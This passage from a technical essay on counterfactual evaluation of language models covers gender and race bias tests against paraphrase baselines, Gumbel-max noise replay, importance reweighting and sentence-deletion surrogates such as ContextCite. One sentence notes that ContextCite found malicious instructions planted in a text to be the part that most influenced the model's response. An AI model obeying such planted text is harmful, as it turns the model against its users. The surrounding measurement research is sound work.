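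Yang and colleagues also tried a third baseline, adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" before the description. Both style edits often caused significantly more change than this baseline did, while the gender edits never did. However, the style edits typically altered more than half the tokens, far more than adding one sentence does. The added sentence also may not be neutral, since having family nearby could reasonably affect whether a patient can manage at home.

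The paraphrases are open to the same objection. In one description, a 28-year-old woman reports a "somewhat intense" ache in her arms when she sneezes. GPT-5.2 matched the gender swap's one-token change by replacing "somewhat" with "fairly", which could make the ache sound a little worse. It matched the colourful edit by rewriting the whole description, adding that the pain was more of an ache than a sharp stab and asking whether it was urgent. A doctor might well consider either addition.

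On the question about visiting a clinic, the paraphrases matched to the uncertainty edit flipped the larger model's answers 10 points more often than the edit did. This would be surprising if the paraphrases had preserved the meaning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase that alters meaning makes their test too strict. For most of the heavier edits, though, the paraphrase changed fewer tokens than the target, which makes the test too lenient. They doubt that this shortfall explains the result for colourful language, because half of the paraphrases for that edit changed at least 97% of the target number of tokens.

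An evaluator could get closer to answering the original question by keeping the patient's gender the same and changing only how the text expresses it, for example from "a 28-year-old man" to "male, 28". This would directly measure how much the versions of the treatment differ.

To check that the method can find an effect at all, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in each description and asked the models whether the patient was male. The answers changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more than under the paraphrases. Adding a year to the patient's age barely changed the answers. So the test can detect a very large effect and mostly doesn't flag a trivial one, but neither check shows whether it would detect a modest gender effect in 100 descriptions.

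### Equal change in different directions

An edit that does not significantly exceed the paraphrase baseline may still have an effect. On MedQA, the gap between gender swaps and paraphrases was 0.8 points. The reported p-value of 0.27 implies a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +3 points, so gender could account for a few extra flips per hundred questions, or for none. Yang and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter model, in which gender swaps flipped 7.4% of answers and paraphrases flipped 6.0% (p = 0.04).

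Equal flip rates could still hide a bias. Suppose a paraphrase and a swap from male to female each change 10 of 100 treatment decisions. The paraphrase changes five decisions from treatment to no treatment and five the other way, while the gender swap changes all ten from treatment to no treatment. Both flip rates are 10%, but only the gender swap disadvantages women. JSD and KL divergence have the same weakness, because they measure how far the probabilities moved but not whom the change favoured.

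A small, consistent effect is especially easy to miss this way. Suppose that rewording a prompt shifts the log-odds of an answer, log(p/(1 − p)) where p is the answer's probability, by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Suppose also that changing the patient to female causes the same kind of random shift and lowers the log-odds by a further 0.5 every time. If distance is measured by the squared shift, the average is 4 for paraphrases and 4.25 for gender swaps. With 400 prompts, this difference is less than one standard error, while the difference between the average signed shifts is 0.5, or about three and a half standard errors.

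For cases where they expect an effect in a particular direction, Yang and colleagues use a signed regression:

yᵢ(targeted edit) − yᵢ(paraphrase) = β dᵢ + εᵢ,

where y is the log-odds of an answer, d is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and ε is the remaining variation. A negative β means that making the person female lowers the log-odds.

They applied this to Bias-in-Bios, a dataset of professional biographies, using 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. Two Qwen3 models predicted each person's occupation. Changing the gender in a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. The result was highly significant and nearly the same whether the control was a paraphrase or a fixed sentence. Half the swaps were from male to female and half from female to male, so any general shift the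 control caused would have largely cancelled out.

The larger model's swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrases did. Most biographies made the occupation so clear that a shift of half a unit could not change the answer. For a biography at even odds, the same shift would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. The bias is consistent, but it would rarely affect the outcome in this task.

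The lack of a signed test matters more on DiscrimEval, a set of yes/no decisions about people. Changing the person from white to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73%. None of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase, but all the tests ignored direction. Yang and colleagues note that their regression fits this dataset less well because every change starts from the same reference profile. They could still have compared the average signed shift under each demographic change with the average under its paraphrases. Without that comparison, the shift may be a consistent preference that the tests could not detect.

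Yang and colleagues' replication of Q-Pain also doesn't settle whether the model is biased. Q-Pain contains 50 descriptions of patients in pain, and the original researchers had found that GPT-2 Large, an early language model, was more likely to deny treatment to some racial groups. Yang and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of eight race and gender combinations. After correction, 5 pairs differed significantly, compared with 7 in the original study, and Asian men again fared worst. For 4 of those 5 pairs, a matched paraphrase also significantly shifted the probability of denial. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the apparent racial bias may largely reflect general sensitivity to wording.

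The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Each test compared one shift with zero, and two shifts that both differ from zero can also differ from each other. Three of the five significant pairs involved higher denial rates for Asian men, which random sensitivity to wording would not obviously produce. But the edits also changed the patients' names, so part of the effect could come from particular names.

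A follow-up regression on Q-Pain gave unstable results. For Qwen3-8B, the estimated effect of changing a patient from white to Asian was −0.110 with a paraphrase as the control and +0.315 with a fixed sentence, and neither was significant. The race edit was the same both times, so the difference must come from the controls. In Q-Pain, every edit went from white to another group, so the general shift caused by the control did not cancel out as it did in the biographies.

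### Edits that make a prompt implausible

If an obstetric case describes a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant, swapping her gender produces a pregnant man. A model might treat this as a typing error, infer that the patient is transgender, or recognise the case as an artificial test. Its answer would not show how it treats otherwise identical men and women, because a typical male patient would not be pregnant.

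Studies of treatment effects exclude this situation by assuming positivity, which *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* defines as every individual having a non-zero chance of receiving each value of the exposure. No real patient has an impossible combination, so it appears as a gap in patient data. A language model produces an answer for any text, including one that describes such a combination, so an evaluator can easily overlook the problem.

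A paraphrase baseline can mislead the evaluator when a gender swap makes the case contradictory. Changing a pregnant patient to a man will probably affect the output more than a paraphrase would, because the paraphrased case is still plausible. The evaluator may then attribute the effect of the contradiction to gender. A fairer control would be equally implausible without changing the patient's gender, such as making the pregnant patient 80 years old. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by removing gender-specific conditions from their medical data, so their results apply only to cases where either gender is plausible.

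Automatic word replacement also causes less obvious failures. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) studied edits for testing classifiers that detect toxic comments. One comment was a complaint that an article never mentioned three words related to Islam. Deleting the words left three empty pairs of quotation marks. If a classifier scored the new version differently, the broken sentence might have been the cause.

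Adjusting the rest of a prompt to fit an edit can introduce new differences. VanderWeele gives the example of a town where the temperature is 30 degrees instead of 40. The wind, the air pressure and the temperature in neighbouring towns might also have to differ, and different combinations of these could lead to different outcomes. Similarly, changing only a patient's gender in a prompt may leave an unlikely medical history, but rewriting the history changes other facts that bear on the diagnosis.

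Fryer and colleagues had a language model rewrite whole comments to keep them coherent. In one comment, it changed headscarves to yarmulkes and a Muslim woman to a Jewish man. The new comment makes sense, but it changes gender as well as religion. Human raters judged whether each rewrite was fluent, whether it still referred to the original group, whether it deserved the same toxicity label, and how similar its meaning was to the original's. These checks catch incoherent text, but a rewrite could pass all of them and still change a second attribute. To attribute an effect to religion alone, an evaluator would also have to check that gender stayed the same.

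## Replaying the same randomness under a different prompt

Even when an edit changes only what the evaluator meant to change, a rerun can differ from the recorded response just because it draws new random numbers. Noise replay removes this source of difference by running the altered prompt with the random numbers that produced the recorded response, or with numbers that could have produced it. This gives an estimate of the run-specific counterfactual, although researchers disagree about whether a language model has one.

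### Separating the noise from the network

Replay needs a sampler whose random numbers can be held fixed while the probabilities change. Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues both use Gumbel-max sampling. For each token v in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a random number gᵥ from the standard Gumbel distribution, adds it to the token's logit ℓᵥ, and picks the token with the highest sum:

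token = argmaxᵥ (ℓᵥ + gᵥ).

At temperatures other than 1, the computer first divides the logit by the temperature. To draw a Gumbel number, it takes a random number r between 0 and 1 and calculates g = −log(−log r).

This procedure gives each token exactly its softmax probability. The quantity Eᵥ = −log rᵥ is an exponentially distributed waiting time, like the time until a radioactive atom decays. Since ℓᵥ + gᵥ equals −log(Eᵥ / exp ℓᵥ), the token with the highest sum is the one with the shortest scaled waiting time, Eᵥ / exp ℓᵥ. This scaled time has rate exp ℓᵥ, and the probability that it is the shortest is that rate divided by the sum of all tokens' rates, which is the softmax formula at temperature 1.

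An evaluator can therefore keep the noise and change the prompt. This change affects only the logits. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every step so that they can regenerate the noise for the whole vocabulary. Each state takes 16 integers in the software they use. With the same noise, the altered prompt produces exactly one response.

### Inferring the noise behind a recorded response

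Ordinary logs contain no such record, so Ravfogel and colleagues infer noise that is consistent with the recorded tokens, change the prompt or the model, and replay the noise. Their algorithm works as follows.

1. Run the original model on the original prompt and the recorded response, and save the logits ℓᵥ at each position.
2. At each position, draw a score for the recorded token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σᵥ exp(ℓᵥ). This is the distribution of the highest score, whichever token has it.
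3. Draw a score for every other token v from a Gumbel distribution shifted by ℓᵥ and truncated so that the score falls below the recorded token's.
4. Subtract each token's logit from its score. What remains is its noise, gᵥ.
5. Run the altered prompt, or the edited model. At each position, compute new logits ℓ*ᵥ from the altered prompt and the new response so far, and pick the token with the highest ℓ*ᵥ + gᵥ.
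6. If the new response becomes longer than the recorded one, draw fresh Gumbel noise for the extra positions. Stop when the model produces its end marker.

Many different noise values could have produced the same recorded response, so each run of the algorithm gives one possible counterfactual, and repeated runs give a distribution over counterfactuals.

### One observed token, three answers

A choice between two tokens shows how replay differs from a rerun. Suppose the original prompt gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, while the altered prompt gives A 0.3 and B 0.7. The model produced A under the original prompt. What is the chance that it would still have produced A under the altered prompt?

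An independent rerun ignores the recorded token, so its answer is 0.3.

Let D = g_A − g_B, the noise for A minus the noise for B. Under the original prompt, the model outputs A when log 0.6 + g_A is greater than log 0.4 + g_B, which means that D is above log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41. Under the altered prompt, it outputs A when D is above log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Gumbel-max sampling reproduces the probabilities for each prompt, so D is above −0.41 in 60% of samples and above 0.85 in 30%. Whenever D is above 0.85, it is also above −0.41, so replaying the same noise under the altered prompt would still give A in 0.3/0.6 = 50% of the samples that originally gave A.

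If the model had produced B, then D must have been below −0.41. That is also below 0.85, so the replay always gives B again.

Other samplers with the same probabilities can give different answers. A has a probability of 60% under the original prompt and 30% under the altered one, so both prompts can produce A at most 30% of the time. They may never both produce it, because the two probabilities add up to less than 100%. If the original prompt produced A, the chance that the altered prompt would have too can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. For example, a sampler could draw one random number r uniformly between 0 and 1, and choose A under the original prompt when r is below 0.6 and under the altered prompt when r is above 0.7. This sampler matches both probabilities, but the chance is 0 because no value of r produces A under both prompts.

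| Sampler | A under both prompts | A changes to B | B changes to A | B under both prompts | Chance that an observed A stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max replay | 30% | 30% | 0% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Independent rerun | 18% | 42% | 12% | 28% | 0.3 |
| No overlap | 0% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |

In every row, the model outputs A 60% of the time under the original prompt and 30% under the altered one, so reruns can't show which row is correct.

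### Counterfactual stability

Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. chose Gumbel-max sampling because it has counterfactual stability, a property Oberst and Sontag introduced in 2019 in work on reinforcement learning. This property means that an outcome cannot switch to an alternative whose probability rose by a smaller factor than the original outcome's did.

The property holds because changing the prompt while keeping the noise fixed moves each token's score by log(p*/p), where p and p* are the token's probabilities under the original and new prompts. The recorded token started with the highest score, so another token can overtake it only by moving up more, or down less. In the example, A's score falls by 0.69 and B's rises by 0.56. Suppose A started at 0.5, so its new score is −0.19. If B started at −0.2, it rises to 0.36 and overtakes A. If B started at −1.0, it rises to −0.44 and A stays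 ahead. Both starting scores for B are consistent with the recorded A, so replay gives a probability.

The usual textbook sampling method, inverse transform sampling, does not have this property. It places the tokens side by side on a line from 0 to 1, each with a width equal to its probability, and picks the token whose stretch contains a random number r. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the altered prompt changes these to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. If r is 0.65, the original prompt gives B and the altered prompt gives C, even though B's probability rose by a larger factor than C's. If B were listed first, any r that gave B under the original prompt would also give B under the altered one. The counterfactual therefore depends on the order of the vocabulary, which has nothing to do with the model's behaviour.

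Ravfogel and colleagues also give a uniqueness result for samplers that add independent noise from one fixed distribution to every logit and pick the token with the highest sum. Such a sampler can match softmax probabilities over more than two tokens only if the noise is Gumbel. This form of choice goes back to a 1927 model of human judgement by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe their use of it as an appeal to precedent. A language model's sampler need not have this form, and they acknowledge that other stable samplers exist.

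Many systems exclude unlikely tokens before sampling, for example by keeping only the k most probable. Chatzi and colleagues warn that stability may then fail. Suppose a system keeps the top two tokens, and the recorded token's probability rises slightly while a third token's probability rises enough to push the recorded token out of the top two. The replay then produces one of the two remaining tokens, and one of those may have become less probable.

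Stability also applies only to single tokens, not to behaviours. Even if an edit makes harmful responses less common overall, a replay could turn a harmless response into a harmful one, because one changed token can lead to a very different continuation.

### Replaying responses after an edit

Chatzi and colleagues tested replay on two open models, Llama 3 and Ministral, with about 8 billion parameters each. They edited a token in the model's response and regenerated the rest, so they didn't directly test edits to the user's prompt, although the algorithm is the same.

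In one example, Llama wrote a short story about a captain named Lyra who finds a magical island and loses everything. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence. An ordinary rerun diverged from the original plot within a few words. The replay matched the original for most of the next two sentences, then diverged, and the captain was reunited with her lost love. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words of the story. Replacing "sea" with "blue" gave the story a happy ending.

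These differences come from the edits, since the noise was the same. The "blue" edit shifted some probabilities, and with this noise the shift was enough to change a token. Different noise could have given a different ending, so this example doesn't show that "blue" makes the story happier in general.

A larger test used 2,000 questions from real conversations, with two random token replacements in each response. Replayed continuations were closer to the originals than ordinary reruns were, by edit distance (the share of one text that must change to turn it into the other). This held for both models, and also when the system excluded unlikely tokens. On Llama, replay with inverse transform sampling also came closer to the originals than ordinary reruns did, but by less than Gumbel-max replay.

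Their test for bias is closer to what evaluators want to know. They had the models write census records for fictional people, then changed a person's sex or race and regenerated the rest of the record with the same randomness. In Llama's 114 usable records, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when the researchers changed their sex, and most women's stayed the same or rose. The median incomes of men and women in the original records were identical, so comparing those medians would not have revealed this. Ministral gave Native American and Native Hawaiian people more education when the researchers changed their race to any other, and gave Asian Americans less education when they did the same.

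Ordinary reruns of the edited records would estimate the same average effects as this test, with more noise, so those averages don't depend on replay being the right account of counterfactuals. The changes for individual people do, because a different sampler with the same probabilities could have raised some women's incomes and lowered others'.

### Replaying text through an edited model

Ravfogel and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and edited the model, to test whether supposedly narrow edits leave unrelated text unchanged. This is hard to tell from independent samples, because two samples from an unedited model already differ. Replaying the same randomness through the unedited model reproduces the recorded text exactly, so any difference under the edited model must come from the edit.

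They gave each original model the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, had it write up to 25 more tokens, and then replayed each continuation through an edited version of the model. The most precise editing method they tested was MEMIT, which changes a small part of a model's weights to alter one fact. They used it to make GPT2-XL, an older and smaller model, place the Louvre in Rome and koalas in New Zealand. The replayed sentences differed from the originals by an edit distance of 10–15%. For each of these edits, four of the five published examples were unchanged. But the koala edit also made the model place an unrelated species in Switzerland and Italy instead of Mexico and Central America.

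The researchers also tested steering, which modifies activations to encourage honesty or to shift text from male to female, and instruction tuning, which retrains the whole model to follow instructions. Both changed unrelated text more than MEMIT did. In one example, instruction tuning changed an Egyptian weightlifter in the text to a squash player. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that even small edits have considerable side effects. Edit distance only partly supports this, because a large distance could result from a broad change to the model or from a slight change that altered one choice between almost equally likely words early in the sentence.

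They also replayed 75 sentences in which the original model had mentioned both Paris and the Louvre. After the Louvre edit, 54.6% placed the museum in Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. The 45.4% probably overstates how often the edit fails, partly because three of the 13 prompts already contained "Paris". The researchers had also selected sentences that mentioned Paris, and replay makes the recorded outcome more likely than it would be in a fresh run. For example, an observed A can stay with probability 0.5 when a fresh run would give A only 30% of the time. Fresh samples from the edited model would better measure whether the edit worked. The replays are more useful for showing what else changed. In one sentence, the Louvre's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the date moved back by 200 years.

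### Text that no model wrote

Noise inference works on any text that a model assigns a probability to, including text written by people. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) use it to show students an improved version of their own writing. They infer the noise that would have made a language model write the student's text. They then ask the model for a version with a different score on a marking rubric, and replay the noise multiplied by a factor β of 0.1 or 0.05.

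Replay kept the new text closer to the student's, but the new text matched the requested score less well. With a trained Llama model on short summaries, replay raised similarity from 0.324 to 0.391 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement between the requested score and a judge model's score fell slightly, from 0.688 to 0.668, where 1 is perfect agreement. On longer essays, similarity rose from 0.224 to 0.477 and agreement fell from 0.608 to 0.404. At an earlier stage of training, replay produced summaries with a similarity of 0.795 but no agreement with the requested score, because the noise kept the text so close to the original that the instruction had almost no effect.

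Four teachers each compared 50 pairs of rewritten summaries. In each pair, one rewrite came from this method and the other from a model simply told to make minimal edits. When the teachers saw a difference in how close the two were to the student's summary, they judged the replayed version closer in 62% of cases. They found the two about equally useful.

This is good evidence that inferred noise carries information about a text, but it doesn't show what the student would have written. McNichols and colleagues say that their counterfactuals come from a model standing in for the student. Scaling the noise also changes the sampler. Multiplying Gumbel noise by 0.1 has the same effect as sampling at temperature 0.1, so even an unchanged prompt might not reproduce the original text. Leaving β at 1 avoids this problem when an evaluator wants to isolate the effect of a prompt.

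### The case for treating a rerun as the whole answer

Beckers argues that replay relies on the wrong kind of causal model for a language model. Replay assumes a deterministic causal model, in which the prompt and the noise together fix the response, so a recorded response is evidence about the noise. He proposes a nondeterministic causal model, in which the text so far gives each possible next token a probability and nothing further determines which one is produced. Under this model, a recorded token gives no information about what would have followed any other text.

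From this he derives a theorem: if the altered prompt differs from the original at all, the distribution of responses the model would have given, given the recorded response, is the same as the distribution from simply running the altered prompt. The proof uses the fact that every token depends on all the text before it, including the prompt. Under a different prompt, every new token follows text that did not occur in the recorded run, so no recorded outcome carries over. The theorem would fail for a process in which each step depends only on the current state, because the run under the altered prompt could reach a state that the recorded run had passed through.

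Beckers supports his view with an example of non-identifiability, in which even complete knowledge of the probabilities doesn't determine the counterfactual. Suppose a language model answers "yes" to the original prompt 30% of the time and to the altered prompt 60% of the time, and on this occasion it answered "yes" to the original. A deterministic model of its behavior has to divide occasions into four types, one for each combination of answers to the two prompts.

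| Type of occasion | First division | Second division |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" under both prompts | 30% | 0% |
| "Yes" only under the original | 0% | 30% |
| "Yes" only under the altered prompt | 30% | 60% |
| "No" under both | 40% | 10% |

Both divisions reproduce the 30% and 60% rates, but the recorded "yes" would certainly have stayed under the first and certainly have changed under the second. Beckers concludes that such probabilities are entirely unbounded, but that is true only when the two rates add up to 100% or less. With rates of 60% and 70%, the two groups of "yes" occasions would have to overlap, and at least half of the recorded "yes" answers would have stayed.

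Beckers argues against settling the matter by examining the actual sampler, even though computers generate their random numbers by a deterministic rule. He says the answer would then depend on irrelevant details. For example, if a system takes its random seed from the clock, what it would have answered to a different prompt could depend on when it was run. He argues that people who use language models intend the sampling to be random, and that a theory of counterfactuals should respect that.

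On this view, counterfactual stability is a bias towards outputs similar to the recorded one, which may suit some purposes. He thinks it is the wrong choice when searching for explanations, because the aim there is to find a small change to the prompt that produces a very different response, and this bias makes such changes harder to find.

Beckers also points out that Gumbel-max sampling has effects that stability does not require. In an example from Lally and colleagues, three outcomes have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the model produces the second. The altered prompt changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0 and 0.6. A rerun gives the first outcome 40% of the time and the third 60%, which already satisfies stability. Gumbel-max replay gives 35% and 65%, and Beckers sees no reason for this extra shift.

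Beckers adds stability by taking the ordinary probabilities under the altered prompt, excluding the outcomes that stability forbids, and rescaling the rest. This needs no noise, but it can produce outcomes at the wrong average rate, a problem he does not discuss. In the two-token example, an observed A would stay with probability 0.3, because stability excludes nothing, and an observed B would always stay. Averaged over recorded responses, A would appear in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of the counterfactuals, although the model outputs A 30% of the time under the altered prompt. Under Gumbel-max replay, an observed A stays with probability 0.5, which gives the correct rate of 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. The shift that Beckers criticises helps replay keep these averages correct.

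The unbiased version of Beckers's account doesn't have this problem with averages, but its treatment of trivial edits is harder to accept. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and produces 417. Suppose also that adding a space to the prompt leaves every probability unchanged. This version implies a 99.9% probability that the model would have produced a different number with the extra space, whereas replay gives 417 again. Beckers's answer is defensible if the sampler's choice is truly random, because the first draw doesn't determine how a second would have come out. But replay gives a more natural answer to someone asking whether the extra space mattered to that response.

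### Fewer samples for the same comparison

Replay can help estimate how a prompt change affects the rate of a behaviour, however this dispute is resolved. If the recorded responses are an ordinary sample from the original prompt, their replays are an ordinary sample from the altered one. The difference between the two samples' behaviour rates is therefore correct on average as an estimate of the effect. It also usually varies less than it would with independent samples, because each response and its replay use the same randomness.

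In the two-token example, the difference between two independent runs has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.45. Under replay, the output changes from A to B in 30% of pairs and never from B to A, so the variance is 0.3 − 0.3² = 0.21. An evaluator would need fewer than half as many pairs for the same precision. The reduction is larger for small effects. Detecting a fall in a behaviour's rate from 50% to 45% takes about 1,560 independent responses to each prompt, but only about 150 replayed pairs if the behaviour is a choice between two tokens.

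Replaying the randomness usually helps less with long responses. If each token had a 98% chance of staying the same after the prompt edit, a 100-token response would stay identical only 13% of the time. After the two responses diverge, the noise for the fiftieth token may apply to a different part of the sentence in each, so sharing it no longer makes them much more alike. An evaluator can measure how much replaying reduces variance by comparing replayed pairs with independent ones in a pilot run.

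The averages are correct only if the evaluator replays a fair sample of responses. If replay tends to preserve harmfulness, an evaluator who replays only the harmful responses will overestimate how often the altered prompt leads to harm, just as replaying only the observed As gives a rate of 50% instead of 30%.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to comparisons between models by giving different models the same noise. Beckers describes this as a way to compare the models' quality with fewer samples. He does not object to this use, since it involves no claim about what any particular response would have been.

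### Choosing between replay and rerun

Replay and reruns both estimate the behaviour rate under the altered prompt. Reruns are simpler and work on closed models. Replay needs the logits for the whole vocabulary at every step, so it is worth using mainly when the evaluator has the weights and each run takes a lot of compute.

When the question concerns one recorded response, it makes sense to start with the limits that the two rates impose, because these hold whichever sampler one assumes. In the two-token example, the chance that A would have changed is at least 50%. If the limits are too wide to settle the question, any narrower answer depends on an assumption about the sampler, which the evaluator should state. When there are only two possible outcomes, Gumbel-max replay always gives the lowest probability that the rates allow for the edit having changed the recorded response.

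The answer is more reliable when the noise was saved than when it was inferred. If a system samples by the Gumbel-max method and saves its random states, the replay shows what that program would have output with the same random numbers, apart from occasional rounding differences. A developer who expects disputes about individual responses could build a system this way. For a response from an ordinary sampler, the inferred noise is hypothetical, and an equally accurate model of the sampler could give a different answer.

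Both methods require someone to run the model on the altered prompt, so neither can help once the model has been withdrawn.

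## Estimating an untested prompt from outputs already recorded

An evaluator can sometimes estimate the behaviour rate under an altered prompt without sampling responses to it. Reweighting recalculates the rate from responses to the original prompt. A surrogate model predicts the effect of an edit from the effects of other edits to the same prompt. Extreme-value extrapolation predicts the highest rate among many prompts from a small sample of them. Reweighting uses the model to compute probabilities, so it cannot be used after the provider withdraws the model. The other two methods use the model's outputs on other prompts, which an evaluator can collect beforehand.

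### Reweighting recorded responses

Suppose an evaluator has n responses to the original prompt x and has already labelled each one for the behaviour. Some of these responses would be more common under the altered prompt x*, and others less common. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each response yᵢ the weight

wᵢ = P(yᵢ | x*) / P(yᵢ | x),

so that a response counts three times if x* makes it three times as likely. The self-normalised estimate of the behaviour rate under x* is

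p̂* = Σᵢ wᵢbᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ,

where bᵢ is 1 if response i shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't.

To get P(yᵢ | x*), the evaluator feeds the model the altered prompt followed by the recorded response and multiplies the response's token probabilities under the original sampling settings. This takes one pass through the network, whereas generating a 400-token response takes about 400 sequential passes. The evaluator can also reuse the labels, which matters most when people did the labelling.

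Uneven weights make the estimate less precise. The effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²,

is roughly the number of ordinary responses to x* that would be equally informative. If five responses have weights of 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the weights add up to 4 and their squares to 9.36, so n_eff is 16/9.36, or about 1.7. The first response has three quarters of the total weight. The estimate will therefore be at least 75% if that response shows the behaviour and at most 25% if it doesn't.

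Long responses make this worse, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the altered prompt lowers the log-probability of a response by an average of 0.02 per token, each token becomes only about 2% less likely, but over 400 tokens the weight falls to exp(−8), or about 0.0003. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) calls the resulting variance severe and notes that researchers who train models usually correct each token separately. This stabilises training, but it would not give a correct behaviour rate, because a token's own ratio ignores how likely x* was to produce the text before it. Comparing the two prompts' next-token distributions over a fixed response also avoids the product, but does not estimate a behaviour rate.

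The effective sample size can be high even when the estimate is worthless. If five responses all have weights of 0.0003, n_eff is 5, because the weights are equal. But if x can produce every response that x* can, the weights should average 1 over a large enough sample. An average of 0.0003 means that nearly all the responses x* would give are of kinds missing from the record. An evaluator should therefore check the average weight as well as n_eff.

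Truncated sampling can guarantee that the record lacks responses the altered prompt would produce. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose a model answers a question in one word, and the original prompt gives "No" a probability of 0.92 and "Yes" 0.08. With p set to 0.9, the sampler keeps only "No", so every recorded answer is "No". If the altered prompt gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, reweighting still estimates 0, however many answers are on record. In this example, the average weight is a sign of the problem. Each "No" has a weight of 0.4/1, so the record covers only 40% of what the altered prompt would produce.

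Even without truncation, reweighting works poorly when x rarely produces the responses that matter under x*. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) describes the same weakness in a method that reweights a model's responses towards those rated highly by a second model, called a reward model. Pooling responses to several prompts can help. If each prompt contributed the same number of responses, the denominator of the weight becomes the response's average probability across those prompts, so a response only has to be reasonably likely under one of them. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often call sampling from such a mixture umbrella sampling.

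*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) reweights short outputs. A language model writes candidate programs from a prompt containing the input–output examples seen so far, and the weights correct for the difference between this prompt and the initial one. The researchers compute the weights from only the probability of the code under each prompt, ignoring the reasoning before it and the sampling temperature. These approximate weights performed about as well as exact ones, and both needed significantly fewer examples than equal weights. However, the comparison tested how well the weights help to identify a program, and weights that do this well could still give a wrong estimate of a behaviour rate.

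### Predicting deletions that nobody tried

Reweighting treats each altered prompt as a separate problem. When every edit of interest removes something from the same prompt, an evaluator can try some deletions and use the results to predict the effects of the rest. This is worthwhile because the number of possible deletions grows quickly with the length of the prompt. A prompt of 20 sentences has more than a million versions with some sentences removed.

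*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) fits a surrogate model that predicts how deleting parts of a text given to a language model affects a recorded response.

1. They split the text into parts, usually sentences.
2. They create random versions of it, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. For each version, they compute the probability that the model would give to the recorded response.
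4. They convert these probabilities to log-odds and fit a linear model, log-odds ≈ b + Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is 1 if the version keeps sentence j and 0 if it doesn't.

The weight wⱼ is then the estimated effect of keeping sentence j. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many to zero. This suits language models because a response often depends on only a few sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which reuses the procedure, points out that LASSO can also work with fewer versions than the text has parts. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 random versions were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

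The surrogate was tested on question answering and news summaries with two small models, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. One test had it rank new random deletions by the predicted probability of the response, then compared that ranking with the one given by the actual probabilities. Using 32 versions of the text, the surrogate matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients, similarity in meaning, or removing one sentence at a time. It also ranked malicious instructions planted in the text as the most influential part in more than 95% of cases.

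But the surrogate predicts only how likely the recorded response would be, not what the model would write instead. That is enough when the response is one option in a multiple-choice question. The probability of a whole paragraph, however, can fall sharply just because the model would now express the same answer in different words.

Another weakness is that the surrogate is fitted on random versions of the text with about half the sentences missing. For a text of 98 sentences, nearly all versions keep between 39 and 59. An evaluator who wants to know the effect of deleting one sentence needs a prediction for a version with 97, far outside that range. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences from the full text and measured how far the response's probability fell, but they did not check whether the surrogate had predicted the size of the fall.

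### Redundant sentences

A linear surrogate is additive, so each deletion has the same effect whatever else is missing. Redundancy breaks this assumption. Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "The meeting is on Tuesday" and "See you at Tuesday's meeting". When asked for the day, the model outputs "Tuesday" with 95% probability if the prompt contains at least one of these sentences, and 5% if it contains neither. The table compares these probabilities with the best additive fit in log-odds.

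| Sentences kept | Actual probability of "Tuesday" | Additive surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 95% | 99% |
| Either one | 95% | 81% |
| Neither | 5% | 19% |

The surrogate gives each sentence a weight of 2.94, so it predicts that deleting either one will noticeably lower the probability. In fact, the probability drops only when both are deleted. More data would not help, because the fit already uses all four versions of the prompt. Deleting one sentence at a time is misleading in a different way, because neither deletion changes the answer and so both sentences appear irrelevant.

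An interaction term, which applies only when both sentences are present, solves the problem:

log-odds = −2.94 + 5.89v₁ + 5.89v₂ − 5.89v₁v₂.

The negative last term cancels the second sentence's contribution when the first is present. Words can also interact without being redundant. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example of a film review that says "Her acting never fails to impress". Additive methods credit "never" and "fails" separately with making the review positive, although they do so only as a pair.

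The difficulty is finding the interactions that matter. A text of 100 words has about 75 million sets of five. SPEX gives each set T a coefficient F(T) and writes the output for a version v of the text as

f(v) = Σ_T F(T) × (−1)^(number of words in T that v keeps).

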